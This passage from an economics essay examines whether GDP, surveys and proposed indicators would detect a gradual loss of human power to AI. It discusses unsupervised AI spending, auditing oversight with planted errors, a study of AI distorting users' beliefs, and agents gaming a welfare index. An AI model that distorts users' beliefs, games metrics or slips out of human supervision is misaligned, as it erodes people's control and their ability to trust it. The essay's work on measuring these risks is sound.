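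The period when AI is powerful but too expensive for ordinary use may be short. If its price keeps falling by about 94% a year, the strategist would cost $60,000 a day after one year and $3,600 after two. Paul Christiano, who discussed the argument with Kokotajlo, still expects growth to speed up first, because he expects AI to shorten product development so much that firms could put each system to use before a much better one appeared.

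Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but the growth of the world economy only picked up around 1850. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one reader replied that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had been growing about 0.14% a year, a rate that would have multiplied the world's population about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, whereas common estimates are closer to 50-fold. The reader compared the early signs of the industrial revolution to American output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7, or growth of nearly 5% a year and then about 10%, which economists would certainly notice. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his case less than he had thought, but still considered it plausible that power could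 shift well before growth did.

American GDP grew at an ordinary pace in 2025 despite the nearly 40-fold rise in AI output that Korinek and McKelvey measured, which fits the idea that growth lags behind AI. This doesn't show that anyone has lost power. But if power shifted before growth did and before people felt any difference, the gap between statistics and sentiment would give no warning, because neither would have changed.

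People can also notice changes that GDP doesn't measure. The Indigenous peoples of the Americas knew they had lost power when Europeans conquered them, though a violent conquest is much harder to overlook than a slow loss of bargaining power.

### What losing work does to people

The strongest reason to expect people to notice is that losing a job hurts even when money isn't the problem. Work also gives people a structure for the day, contact with others, status and a sense of purpose. According to What Works Wellbeing's *Unemployment reemployment wellbeing* (2017), unemployed people rate their satisfaction with life about 0.5 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. *Unemployment and happiness*, a review of the research, finds that the other harms of unemployment are larger than the loss of income. The harm also tends to grow the longer people are out of work.

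Oparina and colleagues estimate that doubling income adds 0.3 points. At that rate, if half of the 0.5-point drop has nothing to do with income, someone who lost a job would need nearly twice their old pay to be as satisfied as before. If the whole drop is separate from income, they would need more than three times their old pay. These figures are rough because they compare different people and different survey questions. But the warehouse worker's 20% gain would add less than 0.1 points, which suggests that the worker would be less satisfied with life despite telling the Michigan survey that their finances had improved.

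Life satisfaction in China fell during the boom of the 1990s, which may be an example of people reporting a loss of economic power. O'Connor cites research suggesting that rising unemployment and cuts to welfare programmes cancelled out any happiness that growth might have brought. Easterlin concluded that full employment and safety nets make countries happier, which suggests that people don't fully adapt to losing either.

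This harm can be hard to see in a national average, however. If another 10% of adults lost their jobs and each rated life 0.5 points lower, the average would fall by only 0.05 points, about the difference between the United States and Poland in the 2026 rankings. The Michigan index would fall much more, since each extra percentage point of unemployment has gone with a drop of about 5 points in the index. But people who live on a basic income and have stopped looking for work would not count as unemployed, and if their payments were generous, their answers might not lower the index.

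*Unemployment and happiness* finds that unemployment also hurts more where people are strongly expected to work, for example where few people are unemployed. If AI took most jobs, being without one would gradually become normal, and people might mind it less, just as most retired people don't feel ashamed of not working. The first people to lose their jobs would probably be the most distressed, because everyone around them would still have one. But they would be too few to change a national average much, and by the time many more people had lost their jobs, each might be less unhappy about it.

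Evidence about lost jobs is also of little help in understanding people who keep their jobs but lose bargaining power. An accountant whose employer could replace her with software next year still has the same desk, colleagues and salary. She may not discover how little leverage she has until she asks for a raise, and may then blame a stingy employer or a weak economy. The workers who told the Philadelphia Fed that AI was not affecting their jobs may be right, but they would find a loss of this kind difficult to see.

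## Proposed indicators for an economy with AI

If people can lose influence while GDP grows and they still give positive answers in surveys, detecting the loss requires other indicators. Economists, AI researchers and the United Nations have proposed many. Most measure people's welfare, and a few measure their power. Several trackers that started in 2026 follow AI itself, which may change before welfare or power does.

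### The UN's work beyond GDP

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to examine what GDP leaves out. They started from a gap, much like today's, between official figures and what citizens thought was happening to them. Their 2009 report recommended looking at household income and consumption instead of national production, and paying more attention to the median household than to the average.

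In May 2025, the UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which includes Stiglitz. Its *Counting What Counts* (2026) proposes 31 indicators, nearly half of which countries already report for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They include disposable income per person, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness and the share of wealth that the richest 1% own. The group also thinks that GDP growth and public sentiment have diverged, and gives the example of Northern America, where healthy life expectancy stalled in the early 2010s while GDP per person kept growing.

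The indicators are slow. Several arrive two to four years late on average, while GDP appears every quarter. At that pace a country would have seen the effects of the 2021 price surge sometime between 2023 and 2025. The 31 figures also can't show whether a country is doing better overall when some rise and others fall. The group discussed adding a single headline number but could not agree on one. One option was to adjust income for inequality, using a measure such as the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it. A simple version would be

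adjusted income = income per person × (1 − Gini) ÷ (1 − reference Gini)

If the reference Gini is 0.35, a country with an income of $50,000 has an adjusted income of about $44,600 if its Gini is 0.42 and about $55,400 if its Gini is 0.28. A broader option would also reduce income for poor health or a dirty environment, but that requires deciding how many dollars a year of life is worth.

Some governments want no headline number, others want a few, and others want a single index (United Nations, 2026). Talks resumed in November 2026 and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics, and Britain already tracks 59 measures of well-being.

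None of the 31 indicators measures how much influence people have. The indicators for institutions measure satisfaction with public services and confidence in the civil service. A rich autocracy with good hospitals and safe streets could score well on both, and so could a country where robots had replaced the workforce and the government paid people generously. The UN dashboard would be useful for detecting absolute disempowerment, but it could miss relative disempowerment completely.

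### Income by group and "true" unemployment

Publishing growth separately for each income group is a simpler way to show who benefits from it. In the economy of ten households described earlier, total income grew 6%, but only the richest household gained. The average of the ten households' growth rates, which counts each household equally, was 1.5%.

The American figures are less dramatic. From 2010 to 2024, real income grew 1.7% a year for the median household and 2.3% a year for the richest fifth, or about 27% and 37% in total, according to Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*. GDP per person also grew about 1.7% a year, roughly matching the median household's income. Growth looks faster when measured from 2010, because incomes were still low after the financial crisis. The figures are also incomplete, because household income surveys leave out most gains on shares, where much of the AI boom has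 gone.

The Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity, founded by the former bank regulator Eugene Ludwig, publishes a "true rate of unemployment". It counts people as unemployed if they have no job, want full-time work but can't find it, or earn less than about $25,000 a year. By this measure, nearly a quarter of the American labour force was unemployed in 2024, when the official rate was about 4%. Ludwig concluded that the official data were wrong about the economy and that voters had been right.

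Critics object that most of the people the rate counts as unemployed have jobs, so it mainly measures low pay. Calling a cook who works full time for $24,000 unemployed hides the difference between needing a job and needing a raise. The rate was also higher in the late 1990s, just before the Michigan index reached its record high, so it can't explain why people are so much gloomier now.

Ludwig's rate could still be useful for tracking AI's effects. If five accountants in a labour force of 100 lose jobs that paid $70,000 and become delivery drivers on $24,000, official unemployment doesn't change, but Ludwig's rate rises by five points. The UN's dashboard is clearer because it measures income separately. Its rate of labour underutilisation counts the unemployed, people who want more hours, and people who want a job but aren't looking.

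### The Gini-Adjusted GDP per Capita Index

The independent researcher Sivasathivel Kandasamy designed the Gini-Adjusted GDP per Capita Index, or GAGI, in 2026 as an alarm that a regulator could calculate every year from public data. For each country and year,

GAGI = (1 − Gini) × real GDP per person ÷ consumer prices

divided by the same quantity for 2010. A value above 1 is supposed to mean that people are better off than in 2010, after allowing for inequality and inflation.

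The adjustment for inequality works well. In the ten-household economy, average income grows 6%, but average income times (1 − Gini) grows only 1.1%, because the adjusted measure gives the richest household 1% of the weight instead of the 10% it has in a simple average.

GAGI's price adjustment is a problem because it removes inflation from real GDP, which has already been adjusted for inflation. If income per person grows 5% and prices rise 3%, real growth is 1.05 ÷ 1.03 − 1, or about 1.9%. Dividing by prices again gives 1.019 ÷ 1.03 − 1, a fall of about 1%. After ten such years, people could buy about 21% more, but GAGI would be 10% lower even if inequality had not changed.

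Kandasamy anticipates this objection and argues that the two price indices cover different things. The GDP deflator, which statisticians use to calculate real GDP, covers what a country produces, including machinery and exports, while the CPI covers what households buy, including imports. When energy prices jumped in 2021–23, consumer prices rose faster than the prices of domestic output, and GDP did not reflect the resulting loss to households.

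That is a good reason to use the CPI instead of the deflator, but not to use both. If the deflator rises 3% and the CPI rises 3.5%, growth of 5% before inflation becomes 1.9% with the deflator or 1.4% with the CPI. GAGI applies both adjustments and shows a fall of 1.5%. Kandasamy suggests recalculating the index with a single price adjustment but has not done so. He expects the choice to matter much less than inequality does.

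American data suggest the opposite. The Gini coefficient he uses for the United States rose from 0.400 to 0.418, which lowers GAGI by 3%. Consumer prices rose about 44% between 2010 and 2024, which lowers it by about 30%. Real GDP per person rose about 26%, so GAGI falls about 15%, to roughly 0.85. Real GDP is already adjusted for inflation, and adjusting for prices only once would give a GAGI of about 1.2.

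Kandasamy finds that GDP per person is above GAGI in all G7 countries throughout the period, and that the gap has widened since 2022 and is widest in the United States. GAGI is nearly flat in Japan and Italy. But whenever prices rise and inequality holds steady, GDP per person necessarily grows faster than GAGI, and the gap widens fastest when inflation is high. The price surge would therefore have produced most of the widening after 2022 even without AI. Kandasamy himself says that his data don't show AI to be the cause.

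GAGI might even track public sentiment better than a correct index would, because people also seem to keep minding price rises after their pay has caught up. But it would then be a crude version of Morris's price model, not a measure of who benefits from AI.

A companion paper, *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026), proposes a broader index that multiplies scores for people's agency, well-being and economic stability. Multiplying makes a very low score harder to hide than averaging does. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 average 0.67, but their product is 0.16. A government can adjust three things: how much work to automate, how much income to redistribute and how many people have jobs. The formula also gives a minimum level of redistribution, below which no amount of automation makes people better off. The index is one of the few proposals that includes power, which it calls agency, but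 its results depend on many assumptions about how the three scores respond to policy.

### Measures of power

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people. Outside the economy, they suggest measuring how much popular content AI creates and how complex laws have become, since people can't control rules they don't understand.

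Statisticians could now make a rough estimate of AI's share of GDP. Korinek and McKelvey counted $219 billion for American AI computing in 2025, about 0.7% of GDP. Carollo and colleagues find that companies that build AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that AI could make up between 8% and 39% of the economy by 2030.

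In the preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring the share of national income that goes to owners of AI capital. They warn that cloud computing distorts the figures, because a bank that buys servers owns capital, while a bank that rents the same servers has a running cost. AI can therefore look less widespread than it is.

A large AI share of GDP doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost power. If AI companies sell medical advice and films to households, their share can grow while people still decide what the companies produce. Household consumption as a share of GDP, published quarterly and now about 70% in the United States, would be a useful companion figure. It would fall steadily if the economy were increasingly producing for itself, as in the disempowerment scenario. But it also falls in an ordinary investment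 boom, so a few low years would be weak evidence of disempowerment.

Figures on corporate decisions made by AI and on unsupervised AI spending are much harder to find. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) reviewed the available data on economies in which AI agents act for people. They found usable figures on AI adoption, investment, industrial robots and data centre electricity use, but no worldwide data on the tasks that firms delegate to agents or on how often people override the agents.

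Corporate decisions are also hard to define. If an AI system ranks ten suppliers and a manager always picks the top one, it isn't obvious who decided. A manager who overrides only 2 of 1,000 recommendations may have an excellent system or may not be reading them. Reviewing 1,000 in an eight-hour day leaves about 29 seconds for each. An auditor could learn more than the override rate shows by adding 50 bad recommendations to the queue and counting how many the manager rejects. If the manager catches 45, people still have some control over those decisions, but if the manager catches 3, people have very little.

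Unsupervised spending would be easier to count if payments made by AI agents were labeled. To interpret the figure, researchers would also need to know how much of this spending took place before AI agents became common, since supermarket systems already reorder milk and trading programs buy shares without human approval.

AI companies can already see some signs of AI's influence in their users' conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tracks conversations that users rated, looking for cases where AI distorted someone's beliefs, values or actions. Signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs became noticeably more common from June 2025. By November 2025, about 4% of these conversations showed moderate signs that the user was vulnerable, though severe cases were rare. People who rate their conversations may differ from other users, and the mix of raters can change. The study is more about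 personal influence than economic power, but it shows that researchers can measure disempowerment without asking people whether they feel disempowered.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that AI might soon make growth accelerate without limit. He defined the singularity as the point where growth passes 20% a year, and expected it to leave workers well paid but in control of a vanishing share of output, which closely resembles relative disempowerment. He thought it was at least a century away and that warning signs would appear in time for people to prepare.

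The main idea is substitution, or how much more computing firms buy when its price falls. If the price halves and firms buy 50% more, they spend 25% less on computing, and it becomes a smaller part of the economy. If they buy three times as much, they spend 50% more. Computing can come to make up most of the economy only in the second case. AI computing met this condition in 2025, when spending on it more than doubled although its price fell sharply. That spending was still less than 1% of GDP.

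The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of Nordhaus's six tests every month and adds others, for twelve indicators in all. The table compares Nordhaus's results, which used data through the early 2010s, with the lab's readings for July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Ambiguous | Left out, hard to estimate |
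| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Weak yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | No | Left out, could go either way |
| Computing and software become a larger share of capital | Weak yes | Mild to strong evidence |
| Statistics miss much of productivity growth | No | Left out, no regular data |

The lab rates each indicator by a fixed rule. It fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates many versions of the following years without a transformation. An actual figure higher than 80% of the simulated ones counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one higher than 95% counts as strong evidence. In July 2026, the lab rated two indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

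Six of the twelve indicators are positive. If the indicators were unrelated, two or three would be positive in ordinary times, and six or more only about 2% of the time. But they are related, since three of them concern software and computing equipment. The simulations also hold each indicator at its 2010 level, so one that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually count as evidence. This applies to both strong readings, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in firms' assets, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes as continuing their earlier upward trends. Readings near a boundary can also change quickly. The lab rated real interest rates neutral in an earlier version and mild in July, though its description of them was the same.

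The lab's most interesting measure of disempowerment is the network-adjusted capital share, which is the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital across its whole supply chain. Suppose a company sells a phone for $100, of which it pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 for its owners and pays $50 to a supplier. The supplier pays $10 in wages and keeps $40, so owners of capital receive $70 in total. If they received the full $100, machines would be making both the phone and the machines that make it, and nobody would earn a wage at any stage. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

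### Trackers of AI use and employment

GDP and income shares change slowly, so several groups now track AI's effects more directly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, which began in June 2026, combine payroll records, government data and surveys. They also use Anthropic's figures on whether people hand whole tasks to its AI or work alongside it. Private foundations fund the project, so it doesn't rely on a government budget, but much of the data comes from companies that could stop sharing it.

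Recent surveys differ even on basic questions, with some putting AI use at work close to 50% and rising, and another finding a fall. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey of how workers use AI in their jobs, which is more informative than asking only whether they use it. Someone who has AI check one email a week and someone who has it write all their reports both count as users, but only the second is close to handing over the job.

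Layoff announcements look more dramatic. Kandasamy uses figures from the consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which records the reasons American employers give for cutting jobs. Employers blamed AI for 4,247 cuts in 2023, 54,836 in 2025 and 27,645 in the first three months of 2026. In March 2026, AI was the reason they gave most often.

The series exaggerates the growth because the firm only began recording AI as a reason in May 2023. It also measures what employers say, and an employer with falling sales may prefer to blame AI. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people a year, so the cuts blamed on AI in 2025 were about 0.3% of the total. But announcements miss the jobs that firms never advertise, and reduced hiring accounts for most of the decline that the Stanford researchers found among young workers.

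AI has also made dashboards much less work to build. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *Robot economists' rise*, report that in October 2026 the economist Jason Furman launched Econvitals, a site he had built in his spare time, mostly with AI. Such work used to take thousands of hours. But the site can only analyse existing data, and AI doesn't replace the interviewers, price checkers and legal powers to require answers that are needed to collect it.

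### Independent data and fixed thresholds

Most of the proposed indicators depend on official statistics, and the American agencies that produce those statistics are under strain. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting prices in Buffalo, Provo and Lincoln because it lacked the resources. President Trump dismissed its commissioner that August after a weak jobs report. That autumn's government shutdown left a gap in the CPI data that still affects inflation figures.

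The Economic Policy Institute's *Data accountability dashboard* began during that shutdown as a collection of private substitutes for the missing figures. The institute, a think tank, now keeps it partly as a check against tampering with official data. Job postings on the website Indeed usually move closely with the official count of vacancies, so economists would have reason to question the official count if it rose sharply while postings fell. The institute calls these private sources clearly inferior to official data. They can't show how the economy affects households of different races or sexes, for example, so they are least useful for seeing who misses out on growth.

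A dashboard also needs thresholds set before the results are known. Otherwise people who are worried about AI can point to whichever indicators look bad, and people who aren't can say the figures are not yet bad enough. Stanford's rule meets this condition. GAGI's threshold of 0.85, below which an economy might lose the ability to correct itself, is only a suggestion for governments to adjust. The United States may already have fallen below it in 2024 because of the double price adjustment, which shows that a careless threshold can easily produce a false alarm.

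Published scenarios are a better starting point. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, models how AI could change the American economy by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth and 0.1 points to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, nearly one in five workers in cognitive jobs is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

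That fall would average nearly four points a year, compared with the total of 1.6 points that the New York Fed found since the pandemic began. A government could commit now to an official inquiry if the labour share fell by more than two points in a year. The rule should use the change rather than the level, because the level ranges from 53% to 75% depending on the definition. The rule would miss a slower decline, so it might need a second threshold for the total fall over ten years. Anthropic sells AI, which is a good reason for a public body to set the thresholds, even if it borrows the model.

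### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once governments use it for control. People usually paraphrase this as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Once a figure becomes a target, people have more reason to distort it, and they look for the easiest way to move it, which may have nothing to do with what it was supposed to measure.

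Sentiment would be easy to manipulate. The Michigan index was about 9 points higher in telephone interviews than in web interviews, so a government could raise reported sentiment by paying for friendly interviewers. Measures of power could be manipulated too. If regulators taxed unsupervised AI spending, a firm could hire someone to approve all of it without reviewing it, which would increase supervised spending but not anyone's control.

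Kandasamy ran into the problem in a simulation of his index, the Human Utility Factor. Agents that followed his analysis came within 0.2 hours a week of the level of automation that the formula recommends. Agents that learned only from the score reached a high score for well-being with a lot of automation and little redistribution, which he had designed the index to prevent. He concludes that a government using the index would have to enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately.

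That is sensible, though someone could also game the minimum, for instance by relabelling existing spending as redistribution. Using several measures that are hard to move together helps more, as does separating the people judged by a figure from those who produce it. Tests with planted errors are also harder to game, because a manager who doesn't know which recommendations are false has to read them all.

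### Which indicators would separate the five views

Two indicators would together largely separate the five explanations of the sentiment gap: the real income of middle-income households after interest payments, and the network-adjusted capital share. No single indicator separates all five.

| View of the gap | Middle households' real income after interest | Capital's share along the supply chain |
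|---|---|---|
| People feel costs the CPI leaves out | Falls behind official real income | Little change |
| The surveys changed more than the economy | Grows with the economy | Little change |
| Growth reaches too few people | Grows more slowly than GDP | May rise somewhat |
| Official statistics miss what AI gives people | Grows less than people's actual gains | Little change |
| Growth is becoming detached from people | Could rise or fall | Rises towards 100% |

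The income measure best distinguishes the first three views. It would be most useful if researchers could link it to the same households' survey answers, as the Danish study did, and see whether the people whose incomes had lagged were the ones who had become gloomier. Of the two measures, only the capital share could reveal relative disempowerment, which can happen while people's incomes are still rising. Researchers would need a third measure, such as GDP-B, to tell whether AI gives people a lot that the statistics miss.

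The two measures can't distinguish a change in survey method from lasting anger about the price level, since middle incomes could be keeping up in both cases. Michigan could tell these explanations apart by randomly assigning its respondents to a telephone or web interview each month. The difference between the groups would show how much of the gap comes from the method, and the rest would have to come from how people feel.

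The income figures also come out late. The Census Bureau normally publishes household income each September for the year before, so the figures for 2026, the year of the lowest sentiment on record, should appear in September 2027.
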